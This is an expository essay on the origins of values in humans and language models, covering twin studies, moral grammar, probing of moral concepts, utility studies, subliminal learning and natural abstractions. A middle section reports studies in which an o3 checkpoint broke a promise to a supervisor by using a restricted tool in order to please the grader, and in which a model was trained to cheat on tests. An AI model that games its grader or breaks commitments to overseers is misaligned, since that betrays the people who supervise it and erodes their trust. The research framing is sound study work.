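The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller objected in 2022 that shard theory comes too close to treating the mind as a blank slate. Many values are partly *heritable*, meaning that genetic differences account for part of the variation between people. He cited studies of political, religious and moral values, and studies showing that genes affect the structure of the whole cortex.

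Most of the evidence compares identical twins with fraternal twins, who share about half of the genes that vary between people. As *Justice sensitivity is undergirded by separate heritable motivations* explains, the method divides the variation in a trait into genetic effects (A), effects of the environment that make twins alike (C), and everything that makes identical twins differ, including measurement error (E). In the simplest version, the correlation between identical twins is A + C and the correlation between fraternal twins is A/2 + C, so

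A = 2(r<sub>identical</sub> − r<sub>fraternal</sub>)

If a trait's correlation is 0.6 between identical twins and 0.4 between fraternal twins, genes account for 40% of the variation in the trait, shared environment for 20%, and unshared environment and measurement error for the remaining 40%. The calculation assumes that the environment makes both kinds of twins equally alike.

*Genes, Culture and Conservatism* reports earlier heritability estimates for political conservatism of 65 per cent for men and 45 per cent for women, and of 56 per cent from a study of twins raised apart. In the psychologist Timothy Bates's analysis of Australian twins, described in PsyPost's *Twin study uncovers heritable roots of moral thinking*, heritability was 58 per cent for impartial commitment to everybody's welfare and 42 per cent for willingness to harm some people for a greater good.

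Van Lange, Vinkhuyzen and Posthuma (2014), in *Genetic Influences Are Virtually Absent for Trust*, found almost no genetic effect on trust, which is hard to reconcile with Miller's claim that every reliably measured trait is heritable. *Are Moral Intuitions Heritable?* notes that the only earlier direct test of moral judgments, which used a questionnaire based on moral foundations theory, also found little genetic influence. In a review on the website of his book *The Righteous Mind*, Jonathan Haidt, who helped develop that theory, attributed this result to measurement problems in the twin study.

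Still, there is good evidence that genes affect *some* values. Pope accepted this, and guessed that genes explain about half of the variation in a typical trait, including values. He replied that shard theory is about how genes have their effects. Reading ability is also substantially heritable, although reading did not evolve. Genes that affect hearing, attention or the speed of learning can make one child a better reader than another.

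Values could work the same way. Suppose Nora inherits a strong dislike of disorder. At twelve she has her parents' politics, because she has hardly met any others. By forty she has heard many arguments and chosen her own friends, and she has settled on a party that promises strict policing. An identical twin would probably have ended up with similar politics. This would explain why conservatism showed no clear genetic influence before age 20 but did afterwards, a pattern that Miller thought shard theory could not accommodate.

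Some direct evidence supports the idea that genes influence values through temperament. In *The genetics of neuroticism and human values*, Zacharopoulos, Lancaster and colleagues (2016) added up many genetic variants linked to neuroticism, the tendency to worry and feel distress, and found that people's totals were related to which values they considered important. However, the same genes might affect temperament and values separately.

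Miller also argued that genes build hearts and fingers without access to finished ones, so they could build a fear of death in the same way. But a heart forms in much the same way whatever the embryo later experiences, while the content of a learned concept depends on experience. Babies blink at birth, but people don't want banknotes until they have learned what money is. Genes may well affect how strongly people then want them.

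The twin studies rule out the idea that everybody starts with identical rewards and ways of learning and comes to differ only through experience. But they can't show whether Nora inherited a political value or a dislike of disorder that led to one.

### Are moral rules innate?

John Mikhail, a legal scholar and philosopher, argues that people inherit something like a grammar of morality. Most people think it permissible to divert a runaway trolley away from five people and towards one, but wrong to push a man off a footbridge to stop it, and they often can't say why. Mikhail thinks people unconsciously analyse an action into its aims, means and side effects, then apply rules such as a ban on deliberately striking someone. Children judge such cases in fairly sophisticated ways although few adults teach them the distinctions, so he infers that some of this grammar is innate.

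Chomsky's argument about English questions has the same form, but some networks without built-in grammar learned the right rule. Children may still have an innate grammar, but we have to test what a general learner could learn from the evidence before we call a rule innate.

The philosopher Shaun Nichols and his colleagues did this for moral rules. Suppose a child is considering two rules. The narrow one, "don't damage other people's things", forbids ten kinds of behaviour. The broad one, "don't let other people's things get damaged", forbids those ten and ten more, such as leaving a classmate's coat out in the rain. If examples of wrongdoing are drawn evenly from whatever the true rule forbids, each example of active damage has probability 1/10 under the narrow rule and 1/20 under the broad one. After n such examples, the odds have shifted towards the narrow rule by a factor of

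(1/10 ÷ 1/20)<sup>n</sup> = 2<sup>n</sup>

After five scoldings for active damage and none for neglect, the odds have shifted 32 to 1 toward the rule that forbids only active damage. The child can thus learn to distinguish doing harm from allowing it without an innate rule that says so. She must still be able to represent actions and their effects, and to consider both this rule and one that also forbids neglect. Nativists can reply that these abilities already require a good deal to be built in.

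Mikhail and Nichols disagree mainly about how people come to know moral rules, and their disagreement leaves open why people care about those rules. Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser found in 2010 that psychopathic offenders judged moral dilemmas much as other people did. If that is right, people, like networks, can know moral rules without being motivated to follow them.

### Changing the rewards or the cortex

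Two hypothetical sisters grow up in an ordinary family. One has an ordinary human cortex, but her innate circuits reward her when she sees a face in pain and do nothing when she sees a smile. The other has ordinary rewards, but her cortex has a different architecture that learns just as well. The accounts differ on what each girl would come to value.

| Account | Human cortex, changed rewards | Human rewards, changed cortex |
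|---|---|---|
| Pope and Turner | Motives grow up around causing pain, and friendship may never become one | Many of the same broad motives, perhaps attached to different concepts |
| Byrnes | Compassion weakens or reverses | Compassion depends on how the new cortex represents other people's feelings |
| Mikhail | She can still recognise cruelty as wrong, but may not care | She loses any innate moral rules that depended on the old cortex |
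| Nichols | She can still learn the rules from examples, but may have less motive to follow them | She learns different rules if she generalises differently |

Under all four accounts, the first girl could understand cruelty. She might understand it unusually well, since she would pay close attention to it. Under Pope and Turner's account and Byrnes's, the change in her rewards would greatly change her values.

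Byrnes's account gives the clearest explanation of how architecture could affect the second girl's values. If her cortex represented "my stomach" and "his stomach" with entirely separate neurons, she wouldn't cringe when she watched a boy being punched, so her compassion circuit would receive no signal, even though the circuit was normal. She could describe the boy's pain as accurately as anybody and still feel nothing about it. This example depends on the most speculative part of Byrnes's theory, but it shows how two architectures could support the same concept and lead to different values under the same rewards.

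Real people only roughly match these cases. Byrnes points to high-functioning sociopaths, who understand the world and other people but seem to lack some of the usual social instincts. They resemble the first girl, though their brains may differ from other people's in more than their rewards. People born blind are a poorer match for the second girl, because their cortex has the same basic architecture as everyone else's.

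### From people to artificial networks

Humans show that a system that learns most of its concepts can come to care about other people. But all humans have the same basic brain architecture, so we can't tell from them whether a different one would also lead to caring about others, given the same rewards and upbringing.

Comparing people can't fill this gap, because heritability measures only the causes of differences between them. Nearly everyone has two hands, and many of the exceptions are due to accidents, so the number of hands has low heritability even though genes build them. Similarly, if some feature of the human cortex were essential for compassion and everybody had it, it would contribute nothing to the heritability of compassion. An experimenter who trained only transformers would struggle for the same reason to find out what attention contributes.

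Even when genes make people differ, the effect need not come from anything like an artificial network's architecture. Genes affect the wiring of the cortex, which corresponds to the architecture, but they also affect the reward circuits (the training objective), the speed of learning (the training procedure) and the strength of connections at birth (the starting weights). A heritability of 0.5 combines all these effects. It also includes some effects of experience, because people with different temperaments seek out different company.

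Turner's argument applies to AI developers only when they act before any learning has taken place, as genes do. Developers can wait until a network has learned a concept, look for it with a probe, and only then start training the network's behavior. They also choose the rewards, and Byrnes expects that by default they will choose ones unlike any animal's, such as a reward for increasing a company's bank balance.

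## Where the values of language models come from

A language model has no inherited pleasures or pains. If it comes to favour some outcomes over others, the cause must lie in its training data, objectives and rewards, starting weights or architecture. To have moral values, it also needs moral concepts, which are easier to compare across architectures than values are.

### Moral concepts in two designs

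Reblitz-Richardson compared OLMo-2 1B with OLMoE, two models that Ai2 trained on similar text. OLMo-2 1B is *dense*, meaning that every token passes through all of the model's weights. OLMoE is a *mixture of experts*. Each of its layers contains 64 small networks called experts, and a router sends each token through only eight of them.

For each of six moral categories, such as care versus harm or loyalty versus betrayal, a probe learned to distinguish moral sentences from neutral ones on the same topic. The probe's weights define a direction in the model's activity. The cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. In the middle of the dense model, the average cosine between categories was about 0.26, an angle of roughly 75 degrees. So the model represented cruelty and cheating differently, but both differed from neutral text in partly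 the same way. Across layers, the average ranged from 0.22 to 0.27 in the dense model and from 0.22 to 0.29 in the mixture of experts.

Six probes for non-moral features, such as tense and topic, had an average cosine similarity of 0.013, so the moral categories have more in common than six arbitrary concepts would. However, Reblitz-Richardson ran this control only on the dense model. The overlap may also reflect strong emotion more than morality, since cruelty and betrayal are both upsetting to read about.

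The two models also represented dilemmas similarly. One test sentence, which set care against authority, described a nurse who gave a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following the protocol would have meant hours more agony. In both models, the directions for the two conflicting categories accounted for about 12 per cent of the direction for the dilemma, compared with about 4 per cent for unrelated pairs of categories.

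When Reblitz-Richardson added random noise to the models' activity, the probes on the dense model tolerated about 2.3 times as much as those on the mixture of experts before their accuracy fell below 60 per cent. But activity in the mixture of experts is weaker, so the same noise disturbs it more. When the noise was scaled to each model's activity, the ratio fell to about 1.2. The true ratio could be somewhat larger, because the dense model reached the highest noise level tested.

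These results are weak evidence about architecture in general, because both models are transformers and differ mainly in what happens after attention in each layer. A recurrent network might arrange the categories quite differently. Each probe also learned from only 32 pairs of sentences, so its direction is imprecise.

There is better evidence that the arrangement comes from training. With random weights, the dense model had an average cosine of 0.06, and the probes did no better than chance. After 5,000 training steps, the cosine was 0.34 and the probes were 97 per cent accurate.

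*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) compared seven pretrained models with versions that their developers had trained further to follow instructions. Every pretrained model already distinguished five moral categories from breaches of convention. The further training made these distinctions sharper or weaker, depending on the model. Care stood out more in Llama-3.1-8B, while all five categories became less distinct in Qwen2.5-7B. Both are dense transformers, so this difference is more likely due to the developers' training recipes than to architecture.

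Yu and colleagues also pushed each model's activity along these directions while it answered a moral questionnaire. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and category, the answers shifted roughly in proportion to the push. This suggests that the directions can influence what a model says.

### Do models prefer the same outcomes?

A model that can tell cruelty from kindness may have no preference between them. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for preferences by making 23 language models choose one outcome from each pair. The 500 outcomes ranged from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the right to own property. Models may favour whichever option comes first, so the researchers asked each question in both orders.

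Mazeika and colleagues then fitted a *utility* to each outcome, a number for how much the model prefers it. A model doesn't always choose consistently, so each utility has a mean μ and a variance σ². The probability that the model chooses x over y is

P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μ<sub>x</sub> − μ<sub>y</sub>) / √(σ<sub>x</sub>² + σ<sub>y</sub>²))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Suppose "a village gets clean water" has a mean of 1.5, "you receive a pet parrot" has a mean of 0.5, and both have a variance of 0.5. The model should then choose the water with probability Φ(1), or about 84 per cent of the time. If the fitted numbers also predict choices that played no part in the fitting, the preferences form a fairly coherent ranking.

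The predictions were better for larger models. Larger models also had fewer cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. For the largest, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples formed a cycle. The more capable two models were, the more similar their utilities tended to be.

Mazeika and colleagues suggest that models agree because they pretrain on overlapping text, which may also make their representations converge. They did not test this explanation. Other plausible causes are that developers train their models towards similar ideas of a good assistant and mostly use transformers.

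Some of the rise in agreement could also come from a fall in noise. If two models' true utilities have a correlation of ρ, the correlation we expect to observe is

ρ √(r<sub>A</sub> r<sub>B</sub>)

where r is the share of the variation in a model's fitted utilities that reflects stable preferences. With ρ = 0.8, two erratic models with r = 0.25 would show a correlation of only 0.2, while two consistent models with r = 0.9 would show 0.72. Small models do choose less consistently, so they may agree more than their answers suggest.

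Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, seems to have found the opposite trend. Twenty-one models rated from 0 to 4 how wrong the behaviour was in 116 short scenes, such as one in which an employee jokes with competitors about how badly his company did last year. On average, the models judged breaches of care, fairness and liberty more harshly than a representative sample of Americans did, and breaches of loyalty, authority and sanctity more leniently. For almost every developer, the larger and more capable models were further from the human average.

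Both trends can hold, because models can move away from people while moving towards one another. Suppose people give the employee's joke an average rating of 2.0, two weak models rate it 1.5 and 2.5, and two strong models rate it 0.9 and 1.1. The strong models are on average twice as far from people as the weak ones, but only 0.2 apart instead of 1.0. Most of the movement Kirgis found was in one direction, towards less concern for loyalty and authority, which is consistent with this explanation. Models from the same developer also resembled one another, so the agreement is far from complete.

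### Problems with asking models

These studies rely on models' answers about hypothetical cases. Kirgis warns that these answers are very sensitive to wording. Nunes and colleagues had earlier found that models' answers to a questionnaire about moral principles were inconsistent with their answers about concrete scenes.

The language of the question matters too. In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) gave 13 models moral dilemmas in six languages and compared their judgments with those of people who had answered in the same language. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the models scored 0.75 in English, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. A model's architecture and weights are the same in every language, so neither can explain the gap by itself. The models may have scored lower in Hindi because they understand it less well, rather than because they have different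 values in it.

Mazeika and colleagues' most striking result, that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, depends on a further calculation. For each country they fitted a curve of the form

U(N) = a ln N + b

to the model's utility for N lives. If two countries have the same a, the exchange rate between them is e<sup>(b₁ − b₂)/a</sup>. When a is 1, an exchange rate of ten requires a difference of 2.3 in b. When a is 0.1, because the model barely distinguishes ten lives from a hundred, a difference of 0.23 is enough. An extreme rate can therefore mean that the model cares much more about one country, or that it pays little attention to numbers. Mazeika and colleagues note that the same model may deny any such preference when asked outright. They treat the denial as hiding the real value, but the forced choices could also be the less reliable evidence.

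The utilities fitted to forced choices were also tested on open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a burning museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time. That is well above chance when there are many options, but it leaves much of what models say unexplained.

### Same design, different conduct

Developers can change a model's preferences without changing its architecture. Mazeika and colleagues trained a model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, and its political bias fell, including in scenarios outside the training set. Kirgis suspects that differences between developers' models also come from post-training. For example, loyalty often conflicts with honesty, which developers reward. But Kirgis compared only finished models and so could not test this.

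*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) is a study by OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. The researchers followed one model through its training and observed what it did as well as what it said. They studied reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores a model's outputs and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model might learn to do what its developers want, or it might learn to do whatever it believes the grader rewards, which the researchers call *reward-seeking*. These two aims, like the rules "help the user" and "please the rater", usually lead to the same behaviour.

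To separate them, the researchers changed what the model believed about the grader. They trained one copy of it on invented news articles, papers and textbooks in which the grader rewards some behaviour f and OpenAI's leaders prefer the opposite. A second copy trained on documents that reversed the two preferences. The measure is

grader gap = rate of f when the grader wants f − rate of f when the leaders want f

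The gap is large and positive for a model that follows the grader, and negative for one that follows the leaders. If the documents only made f more noticeable, they would raise both rates and leave the gap near zero.

In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a restricted tool, although it can't complete its task without it. Here f is breaking the promise to finish the job. The companion paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), gives the results for two saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training:

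| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader wanted the task done | Broke it when the grader wanted honesty | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in reinforcement learning | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in reinforcement learning | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The versions have the same architecture and pretraining, so the reinforcement learning between them must have widened the gap. The gap also grew, on average, in coding tasks where the documents concerned only style, such as which kind of loop to use. The corresponding gap changed little when the documents described conflicts between users and OpenAI's leaders and left out the grader, so the model had not simply become more obedient to everyone.

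Højmark and colleagues validated the measure on models with known tendencies. When Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, trained an open model from OpenAI to cheat on tests, the model's average grader gap on one style feature rose from 33 to 86 points.

The o3 result comes from one training run. Both sets of documents made the early version break fewer promises, perhaps because they drew attention to honesty. The measure also can't show whether a model wants the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding further changes to its weights.

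The experiment also shows that text about AI can have a large effect on a model's conduct. The two copies of the late version differed only in which invented documents they had been trained on, and one broke its promise almost ten times as often as the other. The documents probably changed the model's beliefs more than its values. It already tended to follow the grader, and it learned from the documents what the grader wanted. The documents were also concentrated in training after pretraining, so the result doesn't show how much the scattered descriptions of AI in ordinary pretraining text affect a model.

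### Which strategy does reward strengthen?

Several strategies can earn the same reward, so reward alone doesn't determine what a model learns to pursue. The simple learning rule from the example of the baby and the juice pouch shows how the starting weights can determine which strategy a model learns.

Suppose a model begins reinforcement learning with three ways of handling a coding task. It tries to give the user what she needs 20 per cent of the time, works out what the grader will check 10 per cent of the time, and writes something useless the other 70 per cent. Either of the first two strategies earns a reward of 1, and useless answers earn nothing. Under the rule, the score of a successful strategy with probability p rises on average by

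α p q

per step, where q is the probability of a useless answer and α sets the size of the step. At the start, the score for helping the user rises by 0.14α and the score for satisfying the grader by 0.07α. The more common strategy gains faster, which makes it more common still.

If the steps are small, then by the time useless answers have fallen to about 7 per cent, the model tries to help the user 80 per cent of the time and to satisfy the grader 13 per cent. The ratio between the two strategies has grown from two to one to six to one, although both earned exactly the same reward. If their starting probabilities had been swapped, the model would have tried to satisfy the grader more often than to help the user.

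Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* lists such "rich-get-richer dynamics" among its main ideas. Geodesic studies the tendencies a model acquires during pretraining and early fine-tuning, before heavy reinforcement learning. If the simple rule is roughly accurate, small differences in those tendencies could have large effects later.

Varied training can help a strategy that starts out rare. Suppose there are N kinds of task in equal numbers, and each has its own useful habit, such as a standard way of laying out a spreadsheet. A habit gains only when its own kind of task comes up, so its average gain is αpq/N. Working out what the grader checks is useful in every task, so its gain is still αpq. It therefore grows faster than a habit whenever

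N > p<sub>habit</sub> / p<sub>grader</sub>

If each habit starts at 20 per cent and reasoning about the grader starts at 1 per cent, this requires more than 20 kinds of task. If reasoning about the grader instead starts at 0.1 per cent, this requires more than 200.

*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with its own toy model. Reward-seeking that starts out less likely can still win if the training is varied enough. When initial likelihood and training variety are both plotted on logarithmic scales, the boundary between where reward-seeking wins and where it loses is close to a straight line. Van der Weij and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, likewise predict that more varied training with the same amount of computation favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

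Trying to help the user is also useful in nearly every task, so training on a variety of tasks should favour it over narrow habits just as much. Whether the model learns to help the user or to satisfy the grader then depends on which was more common before the rewards begin and on the cases where the two conflict, which favour satisfying the grader. The architecture matters here only to the extent that it affects how likely each strategy is at the start.

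### Preferences hidden in numbers

A model's starting weights may also affect what it learns from another model. Developers often train a *student* model on the outputs of a *teacher*, a process called distillation. Cloud and colleagues (2026) gave a teacher a preference for an animal, such as owls, and had it write lists of numbers. Students trained on these numbers became more likely to name the same animal as their favourite. This is *subliminal learning*, in which a student acquires a trait from data that appear unrelated to it. Cloud and colleagues did not find this effect when the teacher and student had independent starting weights, and their theory of why it happens relies on the two sharing them.

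We can see the idea in a simple case. Suppose the teacher and the student start from the same weights, and the teacher's training on owls moves its weights by a small amount d. On any input, including a request for numbers, the teacher's output now differs from the student's by about Jd, where J is a table of how much each output changes with each weight. If the student reduces the squared difference between their outputs, its first step is proportional to JᵀJd. Multiplying this step by d, entry by entry, and adding up the products gives

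dᵀJᵀJd = ‖Jd‖²

This is a sum of squares, so it can't be negative. Any component of the student's step along d therefore points in the direction the teacher moved when it learned to like owls. A student with different starting weights has a different J, so the argument doesn't show that its step will line up with the teacher's.

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) tested whether subliminal learning requires shared starting weights. The experiments used two families of small transformers, Pythia and OLMo, and varied what the teacher and student had in common. Control students learned from numbers written by a model without the teacher's animal preference. The table shows how many of the other students gave the teacher's preferred animal a higher probability than every control did, and by how much those students exceeded their own controls.

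| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among them, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| **Pythia** | | |
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither shared | 19% | 0.8 |
| **OLMo** | | |
| Same model | 86% | 9.6 |
| Same starting weights, different text | 37% | 2.1 |
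| Different starting weights, same text | 48% | 3.4 |
| Neither shared | 37% | 2.5 |
| **Across models** | | |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| One Pythia and one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

Even in the last row, 774 students beat every control, which is well above chance: in 95 per cent of random reshufflings of the results, no more than 229 did. So a student can pick up a preference from a teacher that doesn't share its starting weights. Sharing starting weights helped a great deal in Pythia but made no clear difference in OLMo, where sharing the pretraining text seems to have mattered more. The median rises exclude the students that failed to beat the controls, so they overstate the typical effect.

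Tang and colleagues describe the last row as transfer between architectures, but both families are transformers with similar vocabularies. The result doesn't show whether a transformer could pass a preference to a recurrent network.

The numbers may carry the preference fairly simply, through how often each one comes first in the teacher's lists. When Tang and colleagues replaced the numbers in the training data with random ones that matched only these frequencies, Pythia kept between 40 and 92 per cent of the transfer between copies of the same model. OLMo kept only 5 to 36 per cent, so the order of the numbers or their relation to the prompt probably matters more there.

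They also tried a kind of distillation in which the student writes ordinary text and learns to match the teacher's probabilities for each next token. A liking for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. In 13 of the 30, a teacher from a different model transmitted more than a teacher made from the student's own model, so shared starting weights are not always an advantage.

*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a student acquires its teacher's preference or only its preoccupation, using teachers that hated the animal or colour in question. The original model named a cat as an animal it loved in 8 per cent of its answers. The figure was 42 per cent for students of a teacher that loved cats and 39 per cent for students of a teacher that hated them. The students had apparently acquired the teacher's preoccupation with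 cats but not its preference for or against them.

The result was different for the colour crimson. Students of a teacher that loved it named it as their favourite 65 per cent of the time, against 3 per cent for students of a teacher that hated it. So subliminal learning can transmit an attitude as well as a topic, but if a test uses only teachers that like the topic, we can't tell whether the attitude was transmitted or only the topic. Similarly, a student that mentions cruelty more often after training on a teacher's numbers might have become averse to it, attracted to it or merely preoccupied with it.

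The trait can also change as it passes from teacher to student. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026), a teacher that preferred emerald could raise a student's preference for green more than its preference for emerald. In 75 per cent of the tests, a trait other than the teacher's own gained the most, usually one from the same group. The copying was inexact even though these teachers and students had started from the same weights.

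### How to test the effect of architecture

None of these studies trains models with different architectures on the same data and then compares their values. Researchers could do this by training a transformer, a recurrent network such as Mamba and a hybrid of the two on the same text in the same order, with several random seeds for each. They would then train all the models on the same examples of good conduct, fixed in advance. With reinforcement learning, each model would learn from its own answers, so the models would soon be learning from different data.

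A *diffusion* language model, which fills in masked words over several passes instead of writing from left to right, would be an interesting addition. But it differs in both its training objective and how it produces text. To separate the effects of these differences, the researchers would also need a transformer of the same shape trained on each objective.

Before comparing values, researchers would have to check that every model has the relevant concept, because a model that fails to avoid cruelty might not recognise it. They could then ask each model to choose between, for example, two cheerfully described pranks, one of which leaves a child out of the class picnic. They could vary the wording, the language and whether anybody seems to be watching.

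The examples of conduct should come in two versions. In the first, the rules "reject cruel words" and "reject cruelty" would always give the same answer, while in the second they would disagree on some examples. If architecture acts mainly as a prior, networks with different architectures should differ more after training on the first version. If they still differed after training on many examples where the rules disagree, architecture would affect values more than the grammar experiments suggest.

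The random seeds are needed because copies of one network can learn different rules from the same data, as happened with the English questions. Suppose there are ten seeds per design, and the share of cruel pranks that a model rejects varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. The difference between two designs' averages then has a standard error of

√(15²/10 + 15²/10) ≈ 6.7 points

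A 5-point difference could easily be luck, unlike a 30-point one. Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid would be an easy place to start, since their training was nearly the same. But with only one main run of each, nobody could tell whether a difference came from the architecture, the random seed, or the hybrid's slightly better training text.

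## What this means for teaching AI systems human values

Until somebody compares the values of different architectures directly, people who want AI systems to hold human values have to argue from more general premises. A pessimist might reason like this:

1. Human values are about things as people conceive of them, such as pain, promises and children.
2. A system's architecture strongly affects which concepts it forms.
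3. AI systems have architectures very unlike the brain's.
4. So AI systems may lack the concepts they would need to hold our values.

The AI safety researcher John Wentworth, in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), describes what would follow if an AI's concepts were so foreign that it couldn't represent a faithful translation of "human being". Developers couldn't get it to follow instructions reliably, because it couldn't represent what the instructions meant. If its goal were to keep humans around, it would protect whatever its nearest concept covered, and it might replace us with something that used fewer resources and that we wouldn't call human. Wentworth does not expect this. He gives a 10 to 20 per cent chance that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about AI, is basically right about how alien an AI's concepts will be.

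### How well the premises hold up

The first premise is the most secure. As Wentworth argues in *The Pointers Problem* (2020), people care about trees, cars and other people's happiness, not about the light that reaches their eyes. Someone can even care about the happiness of ghosts, and if ghosts don't exist, that value contains a concept that corresponds to nothing outside the person's mind.

The second premise is doubtful for conventional networks. Gröger and colleagues found that, after enough training, different networks' representations have fairly similar neighbours for each input, though not similar distances between inputs. But Yudkowsky makes a narrower claim in a comment on Wentworth's essay. He wouldn't be surprised if an AI had a concept of electrons much like ours. He expects larger differences in concepts about what one can do, and the largest in *reflective* concepts, whose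 boundaries depend on the thinker's own workings. "Easy to understand" is an example, because what is easy depends on who is trying to understand it. He thinks human values are heavily reflective too. Tests with photographs of cats and teapots can't refute his claim about reflective concepts.

Another commenter replied that anything that predicts people well has to represent what drives them, including their internal states. A language model can predict that a tired man will give up on his crossword without getting tired itself. A further comment points out that an AI unable to grasp our concepts couldn't learn from our science books either, and would have to rediscover physics by itself. These replies make an extreme mismatch unlikely in a model that learned from human text, but they don't show that its concepts match ours exactly.

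The third premise is true, but architecture is only one of the differences between AI systems and people. What a system needs to predict also shapes its concepts. *The AI is the model* gives the example of a tick, whose world is largely made up of things to climb on and mammals it recognises by smell and warmth. A language model has to predict what people write about nearly everything they care about, so it needs far more of our concepts than a tick does, whatever its architecture.

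The argument gives little reason to expect that AI systems will lack our concepts altogether. But they might still apply them differently than we do in rare cases, and that can be enough to cause serious harm.

Imagine an AI that plans the week at a care home. Its concept of a contented resident agrees with ours for 999 plans in every 1,000. In the remaining plan the residents are calm because they are heavily sedated, and the AI rates such plans above all others. If the staff write the plans and the AI only labels them, it makes one mistake in a thousand. But if it searches through n randomly generated plans and chooses the one it rates highest, it will choose sedation whenever the search turns up such a plan. The probability of this is

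1 − 0.999<sup>n</sup>

or about 10 per cent for 100 plans and more than 99.99 per cent for 10,000. The same small error therefore matters much more when the system searches harder. An unusual architecture could cause the error, but so could a few bad examples in the training data.

### Summaries that any learner might find

Optimists often rely on Wentworth's *natural abstraction hypothesis*. *Abstractions are not Natural*, which argues against the hypothesis, describes it as the claim that the world has fairly simple summaries that capture the information relevant for prediction, and that a wide variety of minds should converge on them. For example, examining one tree tells any learner something about other trees. If the hypothesis is true of the concepts in our values, an AI will learn them whatever its architecture.

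*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) makes part of this idea precise. A *latent variable* is something a learner infers rather than observes directly. Let X₁ and X₂ be two observable parts of the world and Λ a latent variable. Λ is a *natural latent* if it meets two conditions.

*Mediation* means that once we know Λ, X₁ tells us nothing more about X₂:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ)

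*Redundancy* means that either part alone is enough to work out Λ, at least approximately:

H(Λ | X₁) ≤ ε and H(Λ | X₂) ≤ ε

Here H is *entropy*, the uncertainty that remains, measured in bits. A fair coin flip has an entropy of one bit. If ε is zero, each part determines Λ exactly.

Suppose we flip a biased coin in two batches of 1,000. If we don't know the bias, 900 heads in the first batch is a good reason to expect many heads in the second. Once we know the coin lands heads 90 per cent of the time, the first batch no longer helps us predict the second, so the bias satisfies mediation. It also roughly satisfies redundancy, because we can estimate it to within about three percentage points from either batch alone.

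Wentworth and Lorell prove that if Λ satisfies mediation and another variable Λ′ satisfies redundancy, then Λ determines Λ′. Each batch alone determines Λ′, so Λ′ must be information that the batches share, and Λ contains all the information they share.

They work this out for the question of whether most flips in the first batch were heads, treating every bias from 0 to 1 as equally likely beforehand. Somebody who sees only the second batch can nearly always tell, with an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty left. The theorem guarantees that somebody who knows only the bias has at most about twice that uncertainty, 0.12 bits.

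To apply the theorem to a person and a machine, we have to assume that they divide the observations into X₁ and X₂ in the same way, that they make the same predictions about them, and that each one's latent variable satisfies mediation. If the person's latent is natural, we could then work it out from the machine's latent, whatever that is. The theorem holds approximately when the conditions do.

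No other kind of latent has this guarantee. The machine might use X₁ itself, the raw record of the first batch, as its latent. This satisfies mediation because someone who already knows X₁ learns nothing new about X₂ from being told X₁ again. The person's latent can then be recovered from the machine's only if X₁ alone determines it. The machine could equally have used X₂, so X₂ alone must also determine the person's latent. The redundancy condition is this requirement that each batch alone determine the latent.

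The theorem applies regardless of architecture, which strongly supports the optimist's case, but its proof shows that it requires little of the machine. A machine that stores a list of flips need not represent the coin's bias or use it for anything, although we could calculate the bias from the list. So the theorem doesn't guarantee that the machine has the *concept*, or that the translation is easy to compute. Wentworth and Lorell expect systems with limited capacity to use natural latents often, because a natural latent is the smallest summary that satisfies mediation. That is plausible, but they haven't proved it.

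Natural latents also don't always exist. *A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026) criticizes the standard examples for covering things like gases, coins, dogs and trees, but very rarely friendship or goodness.

Cruelty shows why this matters. Let Λ be whether some boys were cruel to a cat, X₁ the cat's condition the next day, and X₂ what the neighbours say about the boys. Redundancy fails because a limp doesn't reveal cruelty, since a car might have hit the cat. Mediation also fails because, even if we know the boys were cruel, a bad limp suggests a worse attack and so angrier neighbours. A man's cruelty as a lasting trait may come closer to being natural, because his treatment of his dog last year and this year would be a little like two batches of flips.

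Some moral concepts also include approval or disapproval. A commenter on the same essay observes that people hesitate to call an ambush in war "dishonest", partly because they sometimes approve of ambushes. To learn what counts as dishonest, a learner would have to study what people approve of as well as examples of ambushes and lies. Human text contains a great deal of evidence about what people approve of.

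### Attaching motivation to the right concept

Even a perfect concept of cruelty would not make a system averse to cruelty. Yudkowsky and Wentworth largely agree on this, although they disagree about natural abstractions. In the same exchange, Yudkowsky raises a separate worry that today's methods may be unable to point an AI in any direction its builders intend. He guesses that more of their disagreement lies there, but Wentworth replies that he doesn't expect ordinary training to point an AI reliably in an intended direction either.

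Wentworth calls the underlying difficulty the *pointers problem*. We have to identify what in the world, or in an AI's model of it, corresponds to the concepts in a person's values, and then turn that into a goal the AI can pursue. Training must make the intended concept motivate the AI, rather than a similar one such as "what the rater approves".

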